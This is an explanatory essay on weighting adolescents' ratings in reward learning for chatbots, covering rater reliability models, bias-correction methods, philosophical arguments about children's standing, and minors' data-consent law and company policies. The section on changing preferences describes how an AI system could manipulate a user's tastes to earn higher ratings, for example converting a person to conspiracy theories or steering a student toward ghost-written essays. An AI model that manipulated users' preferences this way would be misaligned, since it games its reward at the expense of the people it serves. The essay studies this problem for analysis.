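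In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) turned this into a method for choosing whom to ask. They simulated 21 teachers, with β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Before each question, a program calculated which teacher's answer would most reduce its expected error. This program learned the hidden rewards more accurately than one that always asked the most rational teacher. It relied on highly rational teachers early on, to find out whether a feature was good or bad, and on less rational ones later, to find out how much the feature mattered.

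The margin by which one response outscores another matters to companies that add several reward signals together, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety. But this experiment gave the program every teacher's β in advance, and all the teachers had the same preferences. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for systematic biases.

### Where the calculation fails

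Now suppose that B is the finished essay from the earlier example, and that its immediate appeal adds 1.5 points to its score whenever an adolescent compares the answers. Adolescents then pick A 38% of the time, and the formula puts the information in each choice at about 0.24, compared with 0.20 for unbiased adolescents. Weighting by information would therefore give the biased labels extra influence. The choices are informative about the lead that adolescents act on, which is now −0.5 points for A, but A's lead according to their values is still 1 point.

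If both groups supply equal numbers of labels and the developer uses the correct β for each, the estimated lead is 0.55 points. B still moves ahead, wrongly, when adolescents supply more than about 86% of the labels, compared with 76% if the developer treats everyone alike. Consistency tests don't prevent this error either, because a student who picks the essay every week passes them.

One possible remedy is to weight individual comparisons. For *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability, D, that the answer someone chose reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β for that comparison with this formula:

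β = σ(k(θ − D))

θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. D depends on the chosen answer as well as the prompt, so a student who turns down the finished essay keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, using training data in which three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. On the larger of their two datasets, the model trained with a varying β answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with about 2% for models trained with a fixed β, at every value they tried. This is good evidence that no single β can correct a bias that most labels share.

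These questions had known correct answers, though, and the researchers created the biased labels themselves. The method improved accuracy by at most one percentage point for types of bias that the language model could barely recognise. Judging whether a student who chose a finished essay was biased would be much harder, since the student might have a good reason to want one. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

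### Five schemes

| Scheme | Formula or procedure | Data needed | Main failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | w = 0 for everyone under 18 | Reliable ages | The reward model misses what adolescents want | Prompts where tests have found a strong bias that most adolescents share |
| Equal weight | w = 1 for everyone | None beyond the ratings | Groups that rate more often have more influence | Comparisons with a clear difference in quality |
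| Discount by age | A lower w or β for adolescents | Ages, and a measured β for each age group | Careful adolescents lose influence | A starting value for raters with no history |
| Measured consistency | w = the person's score on repeated comparisons | Repeated comparisons from each person | People with a consistent bias get full weight | Panels of recruited raters |
| Separate reward model | Fit adolescents' scores to adolescents' labels | Many adolescent labels, and the ages of users | The model learns any bias that most adolescents share | Products made for adolescents |

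Excluding adolescents' ratings is easy, but its effect is hard to evaluate because a developer who has discarded the ratings cannot check what they would have changed. Weighting all ratings equally is also a choice about influence, since it gives more to people who submit more ratings. If adolescents supply 5% of the ratings but make up 20% of the intended users, a developer who wants the average user's preferences would have to count each adolescent's rating about 4.75 times as heavily as an adult's.

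Discounting feedback by age requires an estimate of how β changes with age. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* provides one for adults. Liu, Lu and Sun modelled β as a sum of contributions from traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. They estimated the rewards and the β values in alternation, holding one fixed while improving the other. In 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, β was higher than in a reference group by 0.19 at ages 35 to 44, 0.25 at 45 to 54 and 0.28 at 55 to 64. Being somewhat familiar with language models was associated with an increase of 0.20, about as large as the age differences.

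Ghafouri and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship between age and inconsistency among 97 adults in PluriHarms. Their estimate makes it unlikely that a 30-year age difference shifts the inconsistency ratio by more than about 0.1, where a ratio of 1 means no more consistent than chance. The two analyses use different datasets and measure different things. Liu, Lu and Sun also assume that everyone shares the same rewards, so younger adults with unusual tastes would get a low β even if they chose carefully. They treat every comparison as independent, although each person supplied about 28 on average, so their estimates are less certain than they appear. Neither result justifies discounting a 15-year-old's feedback by any particular amount, and the large overlap between ages in laboratory tasks is another reason for caution.

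A discount can also have no effect. If only adolescents rate answers to one kind of homework question, halving all of their weights leaves the best-fitting scores for those answers unchanged, as long as the reward model can score them separately from everything else. The discount matters only where adults' labels also influence the scores.

To weight feedback by measured consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining a person's results on the four tests into one score, either by averaging them or taking the lowest. They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats from each person. They estimate that this adds 5 to 10% to the cost of a dataset.

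Even 20 repeats measure a rater's consistency only roughly. In the example without bias, adults agree with themselves 79% of the time on average and adolescents 61%. After 20 repeats each, a typical adolescent would still look at least as consistent as a typical adult about 13% of the time. That precision may be enough for a panel of recruited raters, but a student who presses thumbs-up twice a month won't provide 20 repeats.

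*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) needs no repeats because it uses comparisons that several people have rated. Its program infers the most likely true preference for each comparison, estimates how often each rater matches it, and uses those estimates to infer the preferences again, until the results settle. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. Under the paper's formula, a unanimous comparison gets at most twice the weight of an evenly split one.

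This method assumes that each comparison has one true preference, which adults would usually determine if they were in the majority. Suppose a teenager disagrees with that majority on 70% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, the program would treat the teenager's vote for B over A as evidence for A and multiply the odds in favour of A by 2.3. Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer, but the method would still treat a teenager with different tastes as unreliable.

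A person's reliability may also change from one evening to the next. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let rewards depend on the rater's state, and a reward model trained on all the labels fits an average over states. Suppose a student normally picks the explanation 73% of the time, but only 38% of the time on the night before a deadline. If 30% of their ratings come from such nights, the pooled rate is about 63%, which implies a lead of 0.51 points instead of 1. A consistency score would penalize this student for noise, even though the time of the rating predicts much of the variation.

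Averaging over many students would not remove this shift, even if their deadlines fell on different nights, because every deadline makes them favour the essay. A deadline shared by a whole school would also make the ratings less independent, so they would contain less information than the same number of independent ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose auditing feedback for such shifts, though they present their idea as a hypothesis and focus mainly on paid workers under stress. Datasets often include timestamps, so a developer could adapt the audit to students by comparing the same people's ratings on ordinary evenings and before exams. If the ratings shifted, the developer could give less weight to homework ratings from exam periods, whatever the rater's age.

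A separate reward model for adolescents avoids treating differences in taste as errors, and it doesn't have to be built from scratch. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that combine features of the answer with features of the rater, so that warmth could be worth more to adolescents than to adults while accuracy was worth the same to both. But a separate model has no adults' labels to dilute a bias that adolescents share, so the finished essay starts half a point ahead. The chatbot also has to identify which users are adolescents, and its age estimates may be wrong.

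This scheme may be more useful for finding problems than for training. A developer could fit separate models to adolescents and adults, list the kinds of prompts where the models' scores differ most, and investigate those before deciding which scores to use. Liu, Shi and Sun stress that developers first need to decide whether they are estimating an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a compromise acceptable to many groups. A method accurate for one target can be badly wrong for another.

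### A study that could settle the choice

Researchers could find out which weighting scheme suits adolescents by having adolescents and adults judge the same AI answers several times. They might recruit 300 people aged 13 to 17 and 300 aged 26 to 40, and show everyone four kinds of pairs: an accurate explanation and one with errors; an explanation and a finished essay; a correction and a flattering reply; and two good answers in different styles.

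Each participant would rate some pairs alone with no time limit and others while a friend watched, in random order. A third set of pairs would show other people's votes, since seeing others' choices may influence raters more than being watched does. One or two weeks later, participants would rate a quarter of the pairs again, with the answers in reverse order and some of the questions reworded. They would also say whether individual answers were good enough for a stated purpose, which would help distinguish weak preferences from careless choices. Interviews with 10 or 20 people from each age group could reveal what they meant by "helpful".

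Finally, participants would take a quiz on the material, look at the pairs again without seeing their original choices, and say which answer they would rather have had. The researchers should compare the overall share picking the explanation in each round rather than count changed answers, because noise alone produces many changes. Unbiased adolescents who pick the explanation 73% of the time would change 39% of their answers between rounds, but the overall share would stay at 73%. If a temporary pull towards the essay had affected their first choices, that share would rise, perhaps from 38% to 73%.

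With 300 people in each group, the study would have about a 90% chance of detecting a difference as small as six percentage points between adolescents' and adults' average shifts. This assumes that each person chooses between an explanation and an essay 15 times in each round, and that people's underlying shifts vary with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Comparing the effects of an audience would require more people or more choices, because each condition would include only some of the pairs.

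If adolescents' choices were less stable but did not shift in any direction, the developer could keep their labels and use a lower β, preferably measured for each person. If their choices shifted towards explanations after the quiz, that would be evidence of bias, although treating the later choice as better is still a normative assumption. If adults shifted as much, the developer should correct everyone's comparisons that involve finished essays. If only observed ratings shifted, hiding votes and collecting ratings in private would be better than discounting anyone's ratings. If adolescents still preferred different answers after the quiz, even when the questions were concrete, the difference would probably be one of taste, and a separate reward model could represent it better than a lower weight.

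## Whether adolescents' preferences should count at all

If researchers ran that study and found that 15-year-olds' ratings were stable and did not favour finished essays, a developer would know what 15-year-olds want from a chatbot but would still have to decide whether to provide it. Unreliable ratings wouldn't settle the question either, since adults who vote carelessly still keep the right to vote.

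Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions in building an AI system around what society wants: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Deciding how reliable a teenager's thumbs-up is (measurement) and how much weight it gets in a reward model (aggregation) does not determine whether the teenager should have standing.

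Baum argues that designers can't leave it to the AI system to decide whose views count, because any procedure for learning people's views has to start with some people and not others. A developer who trains on every thumbs-up has therefore already decided to count everyone with an account. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whichever Twitter users talked to it, and they soon taught it to be obscene.

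Two of Baum's reasons for consulting the public have different implications for teenagers. One is that crowds are wise. If a developer collects feedback for that reason, teenagers' ratings should be included only if they improve the chatbot, and a strong bias is a good reason to leave them out. The other is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, in which case careless raters have as much claim to be included as careful ones.

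### The claim of people who use the product

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that developers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect. About two thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, so by this premise their preferences should count. A developer who can't ask everyone could recruit a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their feedback to someone they trust.

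Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals might need others to represent them because their preferences are hard to find out. That reason doesn't apply to a 15-year-old, who can read two explanations of photosynthesis and say what is wrong with each.

Leaving young people out could also bias the result. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, which could matter for a chatbot that talks to the public. But Baum suggests that excluding children may not matter much if their parents' views count, since parents invest heavily in their children's success.

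The argument that parents can represent adolescents' interests is more convincing for school funding than for chatbots. A student may ask a chatbot about sex, bullying or a parent's drinking because they don't want to ask at home. Their parents may want the best for them and still not know which answer would help.

International law offers some support for including adolescents. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to ensure that every child who can form their own views can express them in all matters affecting the child, with those views "given due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child" (reproduced in Department of Justice Canada's *Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*). In its 2009 General Comment No. 12, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child describes children as people who lack the full autonomy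 of adults but still have rights of their own.

Giving children's views "due weight" means counting them without giving children a veto. Article 12 mentions maturity as well as age, and teenagers and adults overlap so much in laboratory tests that giving everyone under 18 the same reduced weight fits poorly with the article. Its duties fall on governments rather than companies, but UN bodies want companies to follow the same principle. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which the Committee and UNICEF also signed, recommends involving a diverse group of children in the design, development, deployment and review of AI models.

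UNICEF published the third version of its *Guidance on AI and children* in 2025. The guidance drew on a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries. Its ten requirements include the "inclusion of and for children". In June 2026 UNICEF added recommendations for businesses on chatbots and companions in *When AI becomes a friend*.

These documents support listening to adolescents, which is different from training on their clicks. The joint statement classifies training language models on children's data without consent as commercial exploitation.

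### The case for judging on their behalf

People affected by a decision have a claim to be considered, but that doesn't mean their opinions should decide it. Doctors consider a toddler's interests without asking the toddler to choose the treatment. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro describes this as the usual position of children in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003). Adults owe children protection and give their opinions "consultative" force, whereas an adult's opinion about their own life has "authoritative" force.

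Schapiro distinguishes two ways to justify overruling children's choices. One, the proficiency argument, is that children choose badly. But many adults choose badly too, and other adults may advise them but not overrule them. Someone who thinks that adults have a right to make their own mistakes needs a different reason to deny that right to children.

Schapiro's alternative is the attributability argument, which holds that children's choices, good or bad, are not yet fully their own. She compares childhood to severe depression. If a depressed friend wants to quit a job they normally enjoy, it can make sense to attribute the wish to the illness rather than to the friend, who is no longer themselves. Children cause their actions, but they are not yet themselves, because they haven't finished forming the settled point of view from which an adult can endorse an action and take responsibility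 for it.

If Schapiro is right, measuring teenagers' preferences better would not give those preferences authority. A student could choose finished essays every week and still be working out what to care about.

But Schapiro's main examples are a two-year-old choosing pyjamas and a six-year-old who draws on a desk. She leaves finer distinctions, such as between young children and adolescents, for later. It is much harder to believe that a 17-year-old has no point of view of their own. In *What is a child*, PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, raises the related doubt that people don't seem to develop a unified point of view in a way that matches ordinary judgments about who is a child. A 40-year-old who taps a heart icon without thinking hasn't reflectively endorsed anything either, so the argument may count against quick feedback from everybody.

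In the earlier *What is a child?* (1999), Schapiro suggested that young people gain authority over one area of life at a time. On that view, a 16-year-old's ratings might be authoritative about jokes but not about medication. She later changed her mind, and now uses attributability to justify adults' general authority and uses proficiency to decide which freedoms adults should grant. On her later view, evidence that reasoning matures by about 16 would bear on how much say a 16-year-old should have, even if adults keep the final word.

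In Schapiro's account, adults' authority is also conditional on their using it to protect children's interests, including their interest in learning to govern themselves. A company that ignored teenagers' ratings and then trained its chatbot to keep adults talking wouldn't meet that standard. The argument also doesn't show that a company, rather than a parent or a school, should hold this authority.

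A developer's duty to protect users from harm is easier to defend than a general claim about whose preferences count. If a student gives a thumbs-up to advice on how to starve themselves, the developer should not train the system to give more of it. The developer would have the same duty if the user were 30. Banning dangerous answers covers both cases and still lets the developer use teenagers' feedback on everything else.

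A better reason for treating adolescents differently is concern for the adults they will become. A 15-year-old who never learns to write an essay may be worse off for it at 25, and the 25-year-old can't take part in the decision. Someone could try to speak for that future person through what Baum calls proxy measurement, which means estimating what an absent person would say.

The parents who judged answers for the CAREBench dataset said what they thought was suitable for teenagers and did not try to predict what those teenagers would want at 25.

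### Voting at 16

Elections show what happens when a society gives 16-year-olds authority. Austria lowered its national voting age to 16 in 2007. According to Jacobin's *Give 16-Year-Olds Something to Vote for, Not Just the Vote* (2026), the British government announced in July 2025 that it planned to do the same. The article argues that Austria's change did little to restore trust in the country's politics, but it faults what the parties offered rather than how well teenagers chose.

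In *Voting at 16*, Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger (2012) used a survey of 805 Austrians conducted in the weeks before the 2009 European Parliament election. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and the researchers measured the distance between that position and the position of the party each respondent intended to vote for. A small distance suggests that the vote reflects the voter's own views, whatever others think of those views.

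On average, 16- and 17-year-olds were about as close to their chosen parties as older voters were, whether voters or outside experts placed the parties on the scale. The researchers also compared views on European integration and again found no significant difference between the age groups.

The youngest group seemed to know less about politics, though the survey measured this only by asking people to order parties from left to right. Their average certainty of voting was also lower, at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 among people over 30. Differences in interest and knowledge explained very little of this gap. In *Voting at 16?*, Zeglovits (2013) reviewed the Austrian research alongside a Norwegian trial and considered the findings on political maturity somewhat mixed.

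The result on matching votes to views is encouraging, but only 263 people in the survey were aged 16 to 25. If their ages were evenly spread, about 50 were 16 or 17. Comparing 50 people with the 540 or so older than 25 would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, and the gaps in the laboratory tasks were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Austrian teenagers could therefore have been somewhat worse than adults at choosing a party that matched their views without the difference showing up in the survey.

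Austria also prepared its new voters before the 2008 election with a large awareness campaign that included projects and mock elections in schools (Confrontations Europe, 2026). *Are People More Inclined to Vote at 16 than at 18?* adds that the reform came with a stronger role for civic education, and that political interest among 16- and 17-year-olds rose after they gained the vote.

Letting adolescents vote may have lasting effects. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust (2025) reports that Austrians and Scots who could first vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to vote well into their twenties than those who had to wait until 18. Schapiro says adults should help young people learn to govern themselves. Giving them some real authority may be one way to do that.

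A developer could use the Austrian study's method. Teenagers and adults would first say how much they value accuracy, brevity and warmth, and later choose between answers that differ in those qualities. If the teenagers' choices matched their stated values as well as the adults' choices did, it would be harder to argue that adults need to choose for them. This test wouldn't judge teenagers by adults' taste, although a teenager could have adopted both the values and the choices from someone else.

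Even a good result would not make a click equivalent to a vote. Voters know they are helping to choose a government, know the date in advance, hear the parties criticise one another, and get one ballot each. A student who presses thumbs-up may only mean "thanks", can press it 50 times a week, hears no opposing case, and may be judging a chatbot that has just flattered them.

Unequal weights are much easier to defend in a preference dataset than in an election, because the two count people's choices for different purposes. An election gives the winner authority to govern, and democracies count a citizen's vote in full even if the citizen knows little about politics. A reward model is supposed to predict which answers are better, so a developer can give a careless rating less weight without insulting the rater.

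In one respect, teenagers have a stronger claim to a say in how chatbots behave than in how governments do. A student who wants shorter answers in their own conversations imposes nothing on anyone else, whereas a vote helps decide everyone's taxes. But if the developer also uses the student's rating to train the shared model, the student's taste affects other people too.

### When the chatbot changes what the student wants

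So far, the student's preferences have existed before the chatbot learned about them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the AI system can change a person's preferences. In their mathematical model, a person's cognitive state includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change that state, and people in different states may score the same action differently.

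One of their examples is Bob, who initially hates conspiracy theories and would score a system at −100 for showing him one. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each new theory at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The same thing could happen with homework. Suppose a student starts out wanting to learn, and scores a week of explanations at 1 and a week of finished essays at −3, where 0 means having no chatbot. After one week of essays, the student's tastes change for good. Essays are now worth 2 and explanations −1. All these numbers are invented. The best choice for a ten-week term depends on whose tastes count:

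| Tastes used to judge the whole term | Ten weeks of explanations | Ten weeks of essays | What the chatbot should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's tastes in each week | 10 | 15 | Essays |
| The student's tastes at the end of term | 10 | 20 | Essays |
| The student's tastes at the start of term | 10 | −30 | Explanations |
| Both sets of tastes, with neither worse off than without a chatbot | 10 and −10 | −30 and 20 | Neither |

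Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement are closest to the first row. Ordinary training on human feedback is closest to the second row, because people judge an answer after it may already have influenced them.

The rule in the third row can lock people into their existing preferences, though it looks safest here. If the student had started the term already preferring essays, the chatbot would keep supplying them and resist any change in that preference. Under the rule in the last row, no mixture of essays and explanations satisfies both versions of the student, so the only acceptable option is to switch the chatbot off. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

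A short trial might not reveal the problem. Under the first rule, essays are the better strategy only in terms longer than five weeks, so a one-week test would favour explanations. But making a system plan over a shorter period isn't a general solution. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention immediately but loses trust later, so a system that ignores later effects will choose it.

These problems also arise with adults. Bob could just as well be an adult, since adults' opinions change too after they talk to persuasive people or software. One of the eight rules judges a system by how preferences would have developed without it, which may be especially hard to determine for adolescents. A 14-year-old's preferences would have changed a great deal anyway, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's influence from the effects of growing up.

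People also want adolescents' preferences to change in some ways. A good biology teacher makes students care about biology, and few people would call that manipulation. Baum concludes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that someone has to judge which ways of changing people's values are good or bad. Ratings can't be used to make that judgment, because a student may be equally pleased after either kind of change.

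Adolescents may be easier to influence than adults, but there is little evidence about chatbots. In *Beyond algorithms*, an article for UNICEF's research office, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) worry about chatbots' global reach, persuasiveness and increasingly proactive personalities. These concerns are reasonable, but they are not measurements of harm. UNICEF's *AI for children* acknowledges a lack of evidence on how AI affects children's social, emotional and cognitive development.

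Excluding teenagers' ratings would remove the reward for making teenage users easier to please. But a chatbot trained only on adults' ratings would still influence the 15-year-olds who use it, and they would have one less way to object.

Asking adolescents again once they are adults doesn't settle whether their earlier preferences should count, because the chatbot may have shaped their adult views too. Someone who has never written an essay without a chatbot's help, for example, may be perfectly happy about that at 25.

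### Asking adolescents or training for their approval

Schapiro's distinction between consultative and authoritative opinions helps to separate two uses of teenagers' feedback. A developer can consult students, in which case adults hear their reasons, decide what to do and remain responsible for the decision. If the developer instead trains a chatbot to earn students' approval, training favours whatever raises the approval score, and usually nobody reviews each change. Students' ratings can therefore affect a product more directly than anything they say in a meeting.

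A feedback button gives students less of a voice than talking to the developer does. They can't use it to explain that they like being flattered but wish the chatbot would stop. Suppose 20 students tell a developer that its chatbot is condescending when it helps with homework, that they want a hint before the full answer, and that they want the chatbot to write their graded essays. The developer can fix the tone, add the hints and refuse the essays. A model trained only on the same students' clicks might learn to write the essays.

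Consultation can be empty if the developer ignores what it hears. Schapiro argues that adults should, as far as possible, justify their restrictions by principles that young people could eventually accept as their own. By that standard, the developer should tell the students why it refused to write the essays. Article 12 also implies that their views must have some chance of changing the outcome.

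Adolescents could influence AI training through written principles, without anyone needing their chat records. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to compare answers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide who contributes to the list. Teenagers could propose a principle such as "offer a hint before the answer", and adults could discuss it with them before it affected anyone.

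In July 2026, UNICEF held a workshop with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. Its account, *From principles to practice* (2026), reports that companies are unsure how to involve children safely, including whether children should take part in testing and whether consulting caregivers or using synthetic data would be less risky. Participants also observed that focusing only on safety can neglect children's rights to participate and to get information.

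Substitutes for adolescents make sense in tests involving self-harm or sexual content, where taking part could hurt a child. They are much less useful for finding out what adults have misunderstood. A language model that imitates a 15-year-old can draw only on what its training data and instructions suggest about 15-year-olds. It would be better to ask real adolescents about homework help, tone and jokes.

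A developer could also monitor teenagers' ratings without training on them. A sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings on biology answers is a good reason to read those answers. But if the developer repeatedly launches whichever version teenagers rate highest, it is still optimising for their approval, though more slowly.

Training on approval is easiest to defend when every option is acceptable. In Schapiro's example, a father lets his daughter choose her pyjamas, but only from those warm enough for the night. Similarly, a developer could first remove inaccurate, unsafe and flattering answers, then use teenagers' ratings to choose between an explanation of photosynthesis that uses a diagram and one that uses a story. Adults would still have to decide well which options to allow, and teenagers could reasonably ask for a say in that too.

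## Laws and company rules on training with minors' data

Developers need a legal right to train on teenagers' ratings. In the United States, a federal rule requires a parent's permission before a company knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. How companies use most teenagers' ratings therefore depends on state law and on the default settings the companies choose.

### Younger than 13

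The US *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (COPPA Rule) requires companies to get "verifiable parental consent" before they collect, use or disclose the personal information of children under 13 (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, current text). Companies must make reasonable efforts to check that the person consenting is the child's parent, for instance through a signed form, a card payment or a video call.

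Personal information includes names, photographs, recordings of a child's voice, and identifiers such as cookie numbers and IP addresses. It also includes any information about a child that a company collects from the child online and combines with one of these identifiers, so a rated conversation stored under a child's account would normally count. The parent has to agree before the company collects anything, so removing the child's name from a rating afterwards does not make up for missing consent.

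The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, published amendments to it in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*. Companies must now let parents consent to the collection and use of their child's information without also consenting to its disclosure to third parties, unless the service can't work without that disclosure. In its commentary in the Federal Register's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the FTC says that disclosing a child's information to third parties to train AI is not an integral part of a service and needs separate consent.

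That statement covers only disclosure to third parties. A homework app for 10-year-olds, for example, might store their thumbs-up ratings. A parent's general consent can cover the app maker's use of those ratings to train its own reward model, if the notice to parents described that use. The maker needs a second consent to send the same ratings to an outside AI company for training. The ratings could affect a chatbot in the same way in both cases, so the amendment limits who holds a child's data more than what they train a model to do with it.

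The rule applies to services directed at children and to any other service whose operator actually knows it is collecting a child's information. A company whose general chatbot requires users to be at least 13 can have many younger users without knowing which ones they are. If its software flagged a user as probably 11, the company would find it harder to claim ignorance, but the rule does not define how confident an estimate must be to count as knowledge.

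### From 13 to 17

The federal COPPA Rule requires parental consent only until a child turns 13, so a company doesn't need a parent's permission under the rule to train on teenagers' chats. The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices whatever the user's age, so a company takes a legal risk if it trains on those chats after promising not to.

Some states have partly filled this gap. New York's Child Data Protection Act, which took effect in June 2025, covers everyone under 18. A company that knows a user is between 13 and 17 needs the teenager's informed consent to process their personal data, unless the processing is strictly necessary for a purpose listed in the act. The list includes the company's internal operations, but not research and development. Training the next chatbot on a teenager's data looks much more like research and development than like answering a student's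 question, so the company would probably need the teenager's consent first.

California's privacy law bars businesses from selling the personal information of anyone under 16 without opt-in consent, which 13- to 15-year-olds can give themselves. This restricts the sale of a student's ratings, but not a company's own use of them for training.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets 16 as the age at which young people can consent to an online service's use of their data without a parent's agreement. Each country can lower that age to as little as 13, so a 15-year-old can consent alone in some countries but not in others. These ages matter only if the company relies on consent. The GDPR also lets companies process data for their "legitimate interests", unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh them, with particular protection for children.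 A company that trains on this basis doesn't need agreement from the young person or a parent, but it must tell people what it is doing and let them object.

Legal age limits determine who can agree to the use of their data. They were not designed to help developers judge the quality of ratings. For example, a student doesn't become a less reliable rater by moving from a country where the age of consent for data use is 13 to one where it is 16.

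### The switch for training

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts by default, but not on those from its business and education plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. A student's question could therefore be left out of the training data when asked through an education account but included when asked through a personal account at home.

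Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and control a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which determines whether OpenAI may train on the teenager's conversations. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed this setting as off by default. By late November, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as on. Neither page explains the difference, which could reflect a new policy or a correction of the earlier text.

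Defaults matter because many people never change them. Suppose, for illustration, that only a fifth of parents open the settings, and that half of those want their teenager's chats in the training data. Then 10% of linked accounts contribute if the setting is off by default and 90% if it is on, although the parents want the same things in both cases. A large number of participating accounts is therefore weak evidence that families have agreed.

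Teenagers also can't change the training setting while their account is linked to a parent's. A 16-year-old who objects to training has to persuade the parent or unlink the accounts, and OpenAI notifies the parent about unlinking. The parent loses control when the teenager turns 18, but OpenAI says other settings do not change automatically. A new adult's chats may therefore remain in the training data because of a default that neither the parent nor the teenager ever looked at.

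Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company does not train on commercial customers' conversations unless they allow it, for example by sending feedback. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the feedback buttons for everyone in the organisation. As of 2025, Anthropic's terms for ordinary consumers required them to be at least 18, so a 15-year-old who rated a response from a personal account would have been using the service in breach of those terms.

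Google and Meta have made more limited promises about minors. In 2025 Google said it would not train its AI on data from under-13s who used its Gemini chatbot through parent-managed accounts. The same year, when Meta began training on public posts by people in the EU, it said it would leave out posts from accounts of people under 18. Google's promise does not cover teenagers, and Meta's was about public posts rather than hearts or private messages to a chatbot.

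### When a thumbs-up overrides an opt-out

If a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. The OpenAI page that describes this feedback exception does not exempt teenagers. In the June 2026 version, OpenAI explained the same exception without mentioning teenagers. By mid-August, the company had added that parents may manage training for linked teen accounts, without changing the exception.

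The exception, read literally, therefore covers teenagers. But OpenAI does not say outright that a teenager's thumbs-up overrides a parent's decision to turn off training, and its systems may handle linked accounts differently.

The question matters because, with a linked account, the parent opts out and the teenager presses thumbs-up, perhaps without knowing that the parent has opted out. An adult who does both has arguably changed their mind about that one conversation. The conversation may also contain much more than the rated answer. A student who spends an hour writing about a parent's drinking, and then asks about photosynthesis in the same chat, could send the whole chat to OpenAI by giving the photosynthesis answer a thumbs-up.

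Because of the exception, opting out does much less to keep a person's data out of preference learning. A reward model trained on explicit feedback needs rated conversations, which are the ones the exception covers. In principle, a developer could train a reward model entirely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from people who had opted out of training, because their opt-outs would exclude only unrated conversations.

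OpenAI could avoid the conflict by hiding the rating buttons on accounts where a parent has turned training off, much as Anthropic lets organisations hide them. Alternatively, it could keep the buttons, which are the student's main way of complaining, and use those ratings only to find bad answers.

### Guessing who is under 18

Any rule that excludes or reweights teenagers' ratings depends on knowing who is a teenager. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places people in this version if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

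The announcement does not give an error rate. OpenAI's page on parental controls explains what to do if an adult is mistakenly placed in the teen version or if an account leaves it too soon.

Even a fairly accurate system can produce a badly mixed group when most users are adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the software correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of adults. Suppose too that minors pick an explanation over a finished essay 38% of the time and adults pick it 88% of the time, as in the earlier example with biased adolescents. If everybody rates equally often, the two groups look like this:

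| How the software classifies them | Minors | Adults | How often the group picks the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 90 | 90 | 63% |
| 18 or over | 10 | 810 | 87% |

The same error rate in identifying minors can be acceptable for excluding them but far too high for modeling what teenagers want. A developer who only wanted to exclude minors might accept losing a tenth of the adults if minors made up only about 1% of the remaining raters. But a developer who fitted a separate reward model to the raters identified as teenagers would conclude that teenagers preferred explanations, although the actual teenagers preferred essays.

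Real mistakes are also unlikely to be random. If the software relies partly on what people ask about, it may classify university students who need help with homework as minors and miss 16-year-olds who write like adults. Excluding everyone it flags would then remove a particular kind of adult while keeping the teenagers who most resemble adults. An adult who loses access to some features may also prove their age to correct the mistake, whereas a 15-year-old with an adult account has little reason to report it.

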